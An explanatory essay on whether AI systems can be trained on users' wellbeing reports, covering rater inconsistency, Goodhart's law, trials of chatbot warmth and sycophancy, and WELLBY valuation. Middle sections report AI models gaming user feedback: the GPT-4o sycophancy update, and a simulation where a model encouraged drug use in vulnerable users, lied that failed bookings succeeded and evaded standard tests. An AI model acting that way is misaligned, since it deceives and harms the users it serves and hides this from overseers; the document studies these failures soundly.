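They propose a partial remedy in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign to the developer that hidden context may be affecting the ratings. In the example, a wide range could show that students disagree about the grant information, but not how much is at stake for either group.

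Later work has made the theorem more precise and looked for ways around it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves it again in simpler notation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links it to the blandness of many chatbots, since a Borda count favours answers that few people dislike over answers that divide them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that a small error in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour when a developer trains the language model hard on that reward.

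*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) asks how much average utility the Borda winner can lose. If people always choose the answer that is better for them, there is no limit. If they sometimes make mistakes, and all have the same β and utilities between 0 and 1, then

best average utility / Borda winner's average utility ≤ [(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))]².

The best answer is at most 1.17 times as good as the Borda winner when β = 1, but it could be 25 times as good when β = 10 and raters are more consistent. Inconsistency is useful here because people make fewer mistakes when the gap between two answers is larger, so their rate of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. But this works only if the same rate of mistakes means the same gap for everyone, so assuming a common β amounts to assuming a common unit.

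Others have changed the training method instead. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that giving some comparisons more weight during training can make the reward model respect majority and unanimous preferences. This would fix the example with A, B and C, where most users prefer A, but it would not help the poorer students, because the majority prefers essay tips.

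### Ratings with no preference behind them

All these methods assume that raters have preferences to combine. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check this assumption before considering how to combine preferences. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper draws on research into "non-attitudes", answers that people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when interviewers asked them again months later.

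Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes. In another 14, they thought the person formed a judgement on the spot each time, weighing different considerations. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations of a small sample.

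Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms. One rater gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The errors in these ratings may not be random, so averaging many ratings may not cancel them out. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by this amount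 and reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. If the two halves are equally large, dropping one moves the overall mean by about half of 13.19, or 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Seventeen is about 11% of the dataset's 150 prompts, while the published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined. Even 11% is a large effect for a data-cleaning decision that few users would hear about.

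It is also unclear whether the filtered verdicts are better. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how dangerous they are, so a rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one may look inconsistent by this measure. A rater can also be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee validity and that nobody has shown that filtering improves reward models. They also say their checks can't detect differences in how raters understand "helpful" if each rater is consistent. For example, one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

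Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a statistical model with a separate β for each rater does not fully handle unreliable people, because it treats a lack of preference as a noisy preference. They propose that developers show each rater 5% to 8% of the items a second time, which at the lower end adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would identify ratings like the three for "Hello", but they would not show whether a consistent rater cares more than an inconsistent one.

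### From rating an answer to rating a life

This research is good evidence that differences in scale use remain in the data that developers train on, but much weaker evidence about how to correct reports of wellbeing. PRISM participants judge a few paragraphs of text, and PluriHarms raters judge how dangerous a request would be for the world, which may have nothing to do with how the raters feel.

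A person may use a scale differently when rating chatbots than when rating their own life, because scale use depends partly on the topic. If Ana rates chatbots 10 points too generously, a developer can't correct her life satisfaction score by subtracting 10 points. Non-attitudes are probably less common in reports about people's own lives, because most people have thought more about whether they like their job than about whether "Hi there!" is a good reply.

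Even very accurate predictions of ratings can't show that a correction for scale use has recovered wellbeing. Suppose Ben's ratings always rise twice as much as Ana's. His wellbeing may be rising more, or he may report the same change in wellbeing with a larger change in rating. Models based on either explanation can predict every rating equally well.

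## What happens to the reports once a system optimises them

Satisfaction ratings help to predict who will leave a job or a partner, but that evidence comes from surveys in which nobody was trying to raise the ratings. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) applies this principle, known as Goodhart's law, to wellbeing. Reported wellbeing may track actual wellbeing while researchers only observe it, and stop tracking it once a government or an AI system tries to raise the reports.

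### Why a good measure can be a poor target

Any change in a person's report has two parts:

change in report = change in wellbeing + change in distortion.

Distortion here means everything else that moves the answer, such as a compliment just before the question. Suppose both parts are normally distributed, independent of each other and centred on zero. The share of a reported change that we should expect to be real is then

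variance of wellbeing changes / (variance of wellbeing changes + variance of distortions).

Unemployment and widowhood have large effects on people's lives. If those effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and distortions in the reports have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 92% of a reported change is real. A developer comparing versions of a chatbot is looking at much smaller effects, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1. With the same distortions, only 10% of a reported change is real. If the best version raises the average report by half a point, we should expect wellbeing to have risen by 0.05 points.

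Under these assumptions, choosing the version with the highest reported wellbeing still does a little good. But it can do harm if the versions that distort answers most are also bad for people, as a flattering assistant might be.

A system can raise the average report in four ways without making anyone better off. It can please people at the moment they answer. It can lower their expectations, so that the same life gets a higher score. It can get them to give a higher number for some other reason, such as politeness or the wording of the question. Or it can lose the users who give low answers. Nobody has to intend any of this, because training makes whatever raised the score more probable.

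### Pleasing users at the moment they answer

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

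The case does not isolate the effect of the thumbs, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. But OpenAI's user test had the same weakness as the new training signal, since flattery that earns a thumbs-up in training also earns one in the test. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs, preferences and usage with other users', and the results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it.

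Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tried training on this kind of feedback in simulation. They started with a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use among simulated users who wanted approval for it. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

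Not every user rewards harmful encouragement, so the researchers also ran the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average would barely show this, because even if every vulnerable user's rating rose from 0 to 1, the overall average would rise by only 0.02. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

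Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. When the researchers let a model trained on the therapy conversations write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

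These experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They concede that one of the four settings, in which people enjoy the harmful things the model nudges them into, is unrealistic. The model was also very small by today's standards. The results are good evidence that training can find exploitable users where they exist, but not evidence of how many there are.

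Newer models still behave in ways that could win approval at users' expense. *Eudaimonia*, a 2026 benchmark by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, tested 22 models on 969 messages taken or adapted from real chatbot conversations. It made 3,147 checks for behaviour such as flattery, claiming human feelings, standing in for human relationships and prolonging the conversation. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed 27.2% and 30.7% of the checks. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

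Those rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected and rewrote messages to expose such failures. The benchmark also doesn't measure anyone's wellbeing. One of its nine requirements concerns human pronouns, and a chatbot that breaks it may do no harm.

### Trials that measured satisfaction and later wellbeing

Trials with real people can test whether the AI behaviour they approve of also benefits them. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the work on PRISM, ran one of the largest. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". Participants rated each conversation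 and answered questions about their mental and social health before and after the four weeks.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with.

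In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most asked about health, careers or relationships, and the others chatted casually. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app designed to support students' wellbeing.

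| Trial | Users' response to the AI | Later wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Rated warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than cold ones, out of 100 | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one; 54.6% chose it from the three | Satisfaction with their social lives 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral version |
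| Luettgau and colleagues | 75% said they had followed the advice | No significant long-term benefit over casual conversation |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Used the app 3.5 days a week, when the study required two | Slightly less loneliness and more sense of belonging |

Appeal and later wellbeing rose together only in the trial of the wellbeing app, where the gains were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a standardised scale. That trial measured appeal by how often students used the app. Neither using an app nor following advice is the same as being satisfied with it, so the first two trials in the table are the best evidence.

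Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect on emotional health at zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average benefit over the month. The warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but they also left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager for AI companionship in future. Their lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so much of their appeal was novelty. A developer who collects ratings after single conversations, as is usual, would overestimate how much people will like such a model a month later.

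In one comparison, people assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics found the chatbot 2.1 points more likeable over the month than people who discussed politics, but ended it with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. A system that learned which topics to encourage from how much people liked the conversations would therefore encourage personal topics, even though they left people slightly worse off.

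In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members saw more people and sometimes asked friends or colleagues what they would have asked ChatGPT. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. The trial did not measure satisfaction with ChatGPT, but it is further evidence that a product people choose to use every day can make them slightly lonelier.

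### Changing what people expect

Rising expectations may explain a result from Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants who used a sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as those who used a neutral one, but were less satisfied with that time. Those with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. With the sycophantic one, the gap was 0.13. The researchers' statistical analysis links the smaller gap to the lower satisfaction. In another of their studies, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

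A chatbot that always responds with understanding could make ordinary friends seem less attentive. It is unclear whether people enjoyed their friends less or only judged them by a higher standard. The same ambiguity makes rescaling hard to detect over years. The researchers registered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The effect of this shift on the score depends on the company's question. If it asks about life as a whole, higher standards for friendship may lower the answers, so optimising the score would discourage the system from raising those standards. If it asks users to compare the assistant with talking to a friend, the assistant's score rises as their view of talking to a friend worsens. These trials show that three weeks of conversation may be enough to change expectations, but each chatbot's style was fixed in advance, so they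 don't show a system learning to exploit those expectations.

### Changing who answers

Suppose a product has a hundred users who are all equally well off. Fifty rate their lives 8, and the other fifty, who give high scores less readily, rate theirs 6. The average is 7. If the second fifty leave, the average rises to 8, although nobody is better off.

The remaining users could even end up worse off. If the change that drove out the second group also lowered every score in the first group by half a point, the average would still rise from 7 to 7.5. A system that tests many small changes could find one that mainly irritates people who give low scores and drives them away, and keeping that change would raise the average.

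Adding up the reports instead of averaging them fixes the problem in this example, because the total falls from 700 to 400. But a total can also rise just because there are more users. A hundred new users who each rate their lives 1 would add 100 points, even if the product had made them all miserable. It is better to keep surveying everyone who was there at the start, including those who leave. In the example, their average stays at 7.

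But former users are hard to reach, and even paid volunteers drop out of some groups more than others. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of those who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those who gave it up for a day. The bonus was $80 for the two-week group and $5.71 for the one-day group, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for dropout.

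Uneven drop-out on that scale could make two equally good products appear to differ. Suppose two versions of a product leave users equally well off, but one loses 11.7 percentage points more of its respondents. If the people who stop answering are 0.85 standard deviations less happy than those who continue, the version with more drop-out will appear to raise wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations. That is as large as the reduction in loneliness from two weeks without AI.

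Governments have done something similar with other statistics. Frey and Stutzer observe that once unemployment became politically important, governments improved the figures by no longer counting some of the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce.

### Changing how people answer

Frey and Stutzer expect both governments and survey respondents to distort the data once happiness becomes an official target. Governments would manipulate the index or choose whichever version made them look best, as Greece and Italy did with their public accounts to qualify for Europe's monetary union. A company could likewise see whether life satisfaction, yesterday's happiness or star ratings had gone up, then choose that as its measure.

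The other distortion comes from respondents, who have a reason to exaggerate once they realise that their answers influence policy. Suppose six users would honestly answer 7 under policy A and 6 under policy B, while four would answer 2 under A and 8 under B. The honest averages are 5.0 for A and 6.8 for B, so B wins because the minority has much more at stake. If everyone instead answers 10 under the policy they prefer and 0 under the other, A averages 6 and B averages 4. The average has become a majority vote, which ignores how much each person gains.

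Few people would bother to misreport their wellbeing in a survey of a million users, where one answer changes almost nothing. The incentive is much stronger when a system uses a person's own reports to decide what that person gets. If everyone who answers below 4 receives extra support, a user at 5 who wants the support has a reason to answer 3.

People misreport happiness even when they have nothing to gain. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, asked people in relationships to imagine breaking up within the next week. On a scale from 1 to 7, how happy would they feel two months later, and what would they say if a survey asked them? On average, people expected to report 0.57 points more happiness than they would feel. About 49% expected to overstate their happiness and 13% to understate it. The gap was 0.49 points for the death of a loved one and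 almost zero for a promotion. (The introduction to the paper calls this underreporting, but the figures show overstatement.)

Nobody can check these answers against true happiness, so the researchers tested the method on coin tosses. They paid 202 people ten cents for every head they reported in ten tosses. People reported an average of 5.59 heads, while honest reports would average 5. A separate group, asked what they would report, said 5.57 on average. So people seem able to predict dishonesty fairly well, at least with coins, and ten cents a head was enough to produce it. In a later version of the paper, Andreoni and colleagues confirm that people who expect to exaggerate their happiness also report being happier now.

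This exaggeration can reverse comparisons between policies because it varies with what has happened to people; a uniform one would do them little harm. Suppose an assistant's career advice brings someone a promotion that raises their wellbeing by 1.7 points but ends their relationship, which lowers it by 2. Their wellbeing falls by 0.3 overall. If they hide 0.57 points of the 2-point loss, their reported wellbeing rises by about 0.3, and the system learns to give the same advice again.

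An assistant can also influence answers more directly. If earlier survey questions can affect an answer, so can the conversation before the assistant asks for a rating. The assistant could first remind the user of their progress, or ask only after a good day.

### Delayed, independent and unrewarded surveys

Asking people later, having someone else ask, and attaching no reward to the answers each help with some of these problems.

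Asking people later reduces the advantage of momentary pleasure. The ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected became less enthusiastic within a month, and Anderson and colleagues want training to reflect lasting progress towards people's goals and less regret. But participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful after three weeks. Delayed questions therefore have to be about people's lives rather than about the assistant.

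Effects on people's lives are small, so detecting them takes many surveys. A company comparing two versions of its assistant would need about 6,300 completed surveys per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, and about 157,000 per version for a difference of 0.01. A large company could collect that many to compare two versions, but not to score each of the millions of responses that training requires. It would instead have to train a reward model to predict, from a conversation, what the user will report weeks later. The system would then maximise the prediction, including its errors, so flattery could be rewarded again wherever the reward model fails to distinguish it from help.

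An independent surveyor can prevent other kinds of manipulation. If an outside body chooses the questions, dates and sample, the company can't pick the most flattering index and the assistant can't choose when users are surveyed. The surveyor can also contact people who have stopped using the product. But respondents will still have spent months talking to the assistant, and their answers will reflect any effect it has had on their expectations. They could also still hide a bad break-up.

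Removing the rewards for strategic answers is an effective way to prevent them. In *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (2011), Frey and Stutzer see no reason to expect strategic answers as long as nobody links the survey to a specific policy goal. This is reassuring about the decades of existing wellbeing data, but it helps a developer much less, because a survey that steers an AI system has such a link by definition. The developer could hide the link from respondents, but only by deceiving the people whose wellbeing the system is supposed to serve.

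A developer who leaves the survey out of training but uses it to decide which version to release is still optimising for survey results. If a hundred versions have identical effects and the developer releases the one with the best result, that version will on average look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. Testing it on new people would remove the bias due to luck, but if it scored well because it had lowered people's expectations, it would lower the new sample's expectations too, and the result would still be distorted.

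Together, these precautions would probably have caught the faults in the GPT-4o update, which many users noticed within days. They protect less well against slow changes in expectations and against harm to a few vulnerable people, which a survey of average wellbeing could easily miss.

### Why better comparisons would not solve this

These problems can arise even if everyone uses the scale the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical scales with equal steps. If an assistant flatters them both into answering 2 points higher while making each of them 1 point worse off, their average answer rises by 2 and their total wellbeing falls by 2. Starting with perfectly comparable answers doesn't prevent this, because the assistant changes how their answers relate to their wellbeing. Likewise, even if the fifty users who answered 6 really were worse off than the others, their departure would raise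 the average without benefiting anyone.

The average can rank policies wrongly even when no system has influenced the answers, everyone is honest and nobody leaves. In the first example of Ana and Ben, the average would still be higher under the policy that lowers their total wellbeing if each of Ben's points represents half as much wellbeing as each of Ana's. Delayed and independent surveys would record the same four answers and produce the same wrong ranking.

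Correcting for scale use with vignettes can give an assistant more ways to influence the result, because the corrected score also depends on how people rate the vignettes. Ana's corrected wellbeing was 1.5 when she rated her own life 6 and that of Lena, one of the invented people, 5. If months of conversation with an assistant led her to think less of a life like Lena's and rate it 4, her corrected score would double to 3, even though she still rated her own life 6.

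## Weaker uses of the reports and alternative objectives

A developer can learn from users' reports without setting a system to maximise them. Some uses require only that a person's answers this month are comparable with their answers last month, whereas maximising the total requires a point on the scale to represent the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. The table orders five uses from least to most demanding.

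| Use of the reports | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Alarm for large falls | A much lower answer from the same person usually means they are worse off |
| Outcome in a randomised test | Neither version changes how people use the scale, the steps are roughly equal, and people with large stretchers don't respond very differently from others |
| Constraint on other goals | The same within each protected group, for as long as the system is in use |
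| One of several measures | The same, plus a judgement about what a point is worth compared with the other measures |
| Sole quantity to maximise | A point is worth the same for every person, on every step and at all times, and nothing else matters |

An alarm might alert staff when a user's answer drops by three points within a month, or when unusually many users report such a drop. Shifters don't affect this alarm and unequal steps affect it little, but stretchers do affect who sets it off. Ben, whose stretcher is 2, has to lose only half as much wellbeing as Ana before his answer drops by three points. That is tolerable if the alarm only prompts someone to check what went wrong.

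An alarm for low answers would also find people who have been miserable for years, but it requires the same answer to mean a similar level of wellbeing for different people. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reports that around 1% of people in the UK scored low on all four official questions in 2014–2016, which cover life satisfaction, a sense that life is worthwhile, happiness and anxiety. Requiring low scores on all four prevents one misunderstood question from setting off the alarm, though it doesn't exclude people who habitually give low answers. Neither kind of alarm detects a slow decline in which people's standards fall along with their wellbeing.

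### What a randomised test can show

Suppose a company gives a new version of its assistant to half of its users, chosen at random, and surveys everyone a month later. Person i's wellbeing is w_i with the old version and w_i + g_i with the new one. Let s_i be any change in their answer that occurs because the new version alters how they use the scale. Then

answer with the old version = a_i + b_i × w_i

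answer with the new version = a_i + b_i × (w_i + g_i) + s_i.

Each user gives only one of these answers. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in their shifters, stretchers and initial wellbeing, so the expected difference between their mean answers is

average of (b_i × g_i) + average of s_i.

Shifters measure how far each person habitually scores high or low. When users are randomly assigned to two versions of a system, their shifters largely cancel out in the comparison between groups. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, the shifters' standard deviation would be 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 10, so with 5,000 users in each group, chance would typically leave a gap of about 0.016 points between the groups' average shifters. The usual confidence interval already allows for this gap, because shifters are part of the ordinary variation in answers. If users chose their own version,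 habitual high scorers might prefer one of them, and a larger sample would not remove the resulting bias.

The stretchers still weight each user's gain, and they can reverse the result. Suppose half the users have a stretcher of 1.3 and gain 0.10 from the new version, while the other half have a stretcher of 0.7 and lose 0.15. Average wellbeing falls by 0.025, but the average answer rises by 0.0125. This example is extreme because everyone with a large stretcher gains and everyone else loses. When the average stretcher is 1, the error is the covariance between stretchers and gains. If their correlation is 0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.29 for stretchers and 0.5 points for gains, the error is about 0.03 points. An error of that size would not reverse a measured benefit of 0.1, but it could reverse one of 0.02. The company can't observe individual gains, but it could ask calibration questions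 before the test and check whether users with large estimated stretchers respond differently to the new version.

The last term, s_i, is the most troublesome for an AI product because random assignment doesn't remove it. The company can test for it by asking both groups to rate the same circles or vignettes after the month. Random assignment should make their average ratings equal unless the new version has changed how people rate. If users of the new version rate the same invented lives 0.2 points lower, their standards may have risen, or the assistant may have changed what they think of those lives. Either is a reason not to take the difference in wellbeing reports at face value.

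The comparison also assumes equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide a simple formula for how far this assumption has to fail before the result reverses. For a scale with K possible answers, let the Ds be the differences between the two versions in the share of users answering above each step. If a reversal is possible, the least uneven recoding that brings the two versions level has

C = |mean of the Ds| / √((K − 2) × variance of the Ds),

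provided that this recoding keeps the answers in order. In the earlier example of a five-point satisfaction scale, the Ds were −4, −2, 3 and 8 percentage points. Their mean is 1.25 and their variance 21.7, which gives the C of 0.155 reported there. A result is fragile when the average difference is small compared with how much the differences vary along the scale.

### Acting only when every plausible reading agrees

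A developer can turn these checks into a decision rule. They list every interpretation of the answers that the evidence allows, then replace the current policy only with one that does better under all of them. This extends Sen's partial comparability, which allows for uncertainty about how much each person's points are worth, to uncertainty about the size of the steps between points on the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest that future research combine the two kinds of uncertainty.

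Suppose a company has 1,000 users, half of them younger and half older, who rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Based on the studies discussed earlier, it allows for recodings with a C of up to 0.2. It also allows for a point from one age group to be worth up to 1.5 times a point from the other. With four steps between ratings, a C of 0.2 means any one step could be from 0.4 to 1.6 times the average step.

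Two proposals would each raise 300 younger users' answers from 3 to 4. The first would also lower 50 older users' answers from 2 to 1, and the second would do the same to 80. The worst cases in the table are total changes in wellbeing, measured in average steps for a younger user.

| | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average answer | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Worst case if only the steps are uncertain | +58 | +19 |
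| Worst case if only the groups' units are uncertain | +225 | +180 |
| Worst case if both are uncertain | +25 | −35 |

The first proposal beats the present policy under every reading, so the company can adopt it. The second proposal does worse than the present policy under at least one reading. If the step from 3 to 4 is worth 0.43, the step from 1 to 2 is worth 1.37, and one point for an older user is worth 1.5 points for a younger user, its gain is about 129 and its loss is about 164. The company has to check the steps and the units together, because the second proposal would have passed separate checks.

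The system can never return to a policy it has left, because each reading ranks the policies consistently and the system moves only when the new policy is better under every reading. But if two proposals both beat the present policy and neither beats the other under every reading, the system will keep whichever it tries first. The rule also favours the status quo. Rejecting the second proposal protects 80 older users but works against 300 younger ones, and the reports can't show whether that is the right choice. The company could collect more evidence about how older users use the bottom of the scale, or ask people to decide.

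The number of choices the rule settles depends on which readings the developer allows. If C could be above 0.225, even the first proposal would fail. Ranking policies by their medians would avoid all reversals from recoding, but it would ignore most of what happens to users far from the middle.

A developer who needs a single number for training could use the worst-case gain over the present policy, which is 25 for the first proposal and −35 for the second. This is safer than the plain average as long as people keep using the scale as they did when researchers studied them. It does not protect against a system that learns to flatter users or lower their standards.

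### Wellbeing as a constraint

A company could also give its system another goal, such as solving users' coding problems, and require that reported wellbeing not fall. If the requirement applies to each group separately, nobody has to decide how many points gained by one group make up for those lost by another. Both proposals in the example would then fail, because older users lose under either. If the requirement applied only to the overall average, younger users' gains could offset older users' losses, and the problem of comparison would return.

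Protecting many groups requires a lot of data. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 completed surveys per version, so doing this for 20 groups would take 126,000. If each group's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version also has a 64% chance of failing at least one of the 20 tests. A company could set a stricter threshold for each test, but would then need even more surveys to detect real harm.

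Using wellbeing reports as a constraint requires stronger assumptions than using them in a single test, because the constraint has to keep working while the system optimizes against it. A system that earns more reward by keeping people online will tend toward the easiest way to keep their reports above the minimum, and lowering their expectations may be easier than helping them. The developer can reduce this pressure by keeping survey answers out of training and using delayed surveys only to decide whether to release a version.

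### Wellbeing alongside other measures

In 2020, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing AI systems' effects on wellbeing. It uses a set of indicators, including objective data and people's own reports, instead of one score. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes the process. Developers work with users and other affected people to identify possible effects, choose indicators for a dashboard, collect data, and use the results to improve the system. They then repeat the assessment.

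Havrda and Rakova give the example of a company whose assistant suggests games, reading and online content for parents and children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families, but it worries that the assistant will reduce the time parents spend with their children or encourage digital addiction, so it consults parents, nurseries, regulators and civil society groups. Parents might be very satisfied with an assistant that keeps their children quiet, so a dashboard that also tracked time spent together could show a harm that satisfaction ratings alone would not show.

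If a dashboard shows that satisfaction rose by 0.2 points and shared time fell by 20 minutes a day, people still have to decide whether the change is acceptable. Combining the indicators into an index for training would require an exchange rate between satisfaction and time, in addition to those between families. Havrda and Rakova also warn that metrics inherently lead to gaming, and present the dashboard as a complement to other safeguards.

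British policy appraisal has a unit for adding up reported wellbeing, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) states that adding these up assumes every individual counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable.

The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) recommended valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A programme that raised life satisfaction by 0.2 points for 1,000 people for two years would produce 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million (£4 million to £6.4 million). That range reflects uncertainty about the value of a WELLBY, but uncertainty about scale use matters about as much. If the group's average stretcher could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the benefit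 at £13,000 per WELLBY would be between £4.3 million and £6.5 million.

The discussion paper chose a constant price per point partly because it was easy to apply and consistent with existing government values for health. The paper also considered converting points to money using the logarithm of income. With one estimate of how much income affects life satisfaction, that method valued one point for a year at around £80,000, more than the roughly £70,000 the government placed on a year of life. It would also have valued a loss of 0.7 points for one person above a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people. With the constant price, these losses count the same, and a one-point gain has the same value whether someone starts at 2 or at 8.

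Dupret and Plant (2026) explain in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* that valuing longer lives in WELLBYs also requires assuming a neutral point, where wellbeing is neither positive nor negative. If that point is 0, an extra year at a life satisfaction of 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs, but if it is 2, the year is worth 5. An AI system that adds up reports over time would need the same assumption whenever its choices affect how long people live.

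*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, treats wellbeing valuation as one technique among several, so British officials don't simply choose the option with the most WELLBYs. They first rank options by estimated social value, then consider risks, the effects on different groups, the cost to the public sector and benefits that they can't express in money. The guide says that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money, and it tells officials to calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worthwhile. The value of C at which a ranking reverses is a switching value for the assumption of equal steps.

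Officials also estimate wellbeing effects from past surveys, whose respondents mostly had no stake in the project under review. A developer who used the WELLBY to train a system on its users' answers would lose that protection, because those users would have a stake in the system.

### Giving more weight to low answers

Even if people's reports were perfectly comparable, a developer might not want to maximise their plain average. Benjamin and colleagues note that putting answers on a common scale is necessary for comparing the welfare of groups but not sufficient. The survey question also has to capture the kind of wellbeing that matters, and someone has to decide how much weight to give improvements at different levels of wellbeing.

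Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues asked the public about those weights in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), since published in *Social Indicators Research*. They recruited 300 people in the UK and analysed 297 responses. Participants rated the life satisfaction of five invented people, typically at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. They also chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, first as patients deciding about their own lives and then as policymakers deciding for a population that included themselves.

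Suppose a patient can keep a life rated 6 or accept a treatment that leads to an 8 but has a probability p of leading to a 4. If the patient finds the two options equally good, expected utility theory implies that

value of the step from 4 to 6 / value of the step from 6 to 8 = (1 − p) / p.

The researchers first offered an even chance of the worse outcome, then lowered it in stages to one in a million until the participant accepted. When participants decided for their own lives, the median ratio for gambles between living states was 2.2, which corresponds to refusing an even chance of the worse outcome but accepting a one in five chance. When they decided for society, the median was 6.1, which corresponds to refusing one in five but accepting one in ten.

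Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society. 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. Neither aversion was detectably related to participants' political views.

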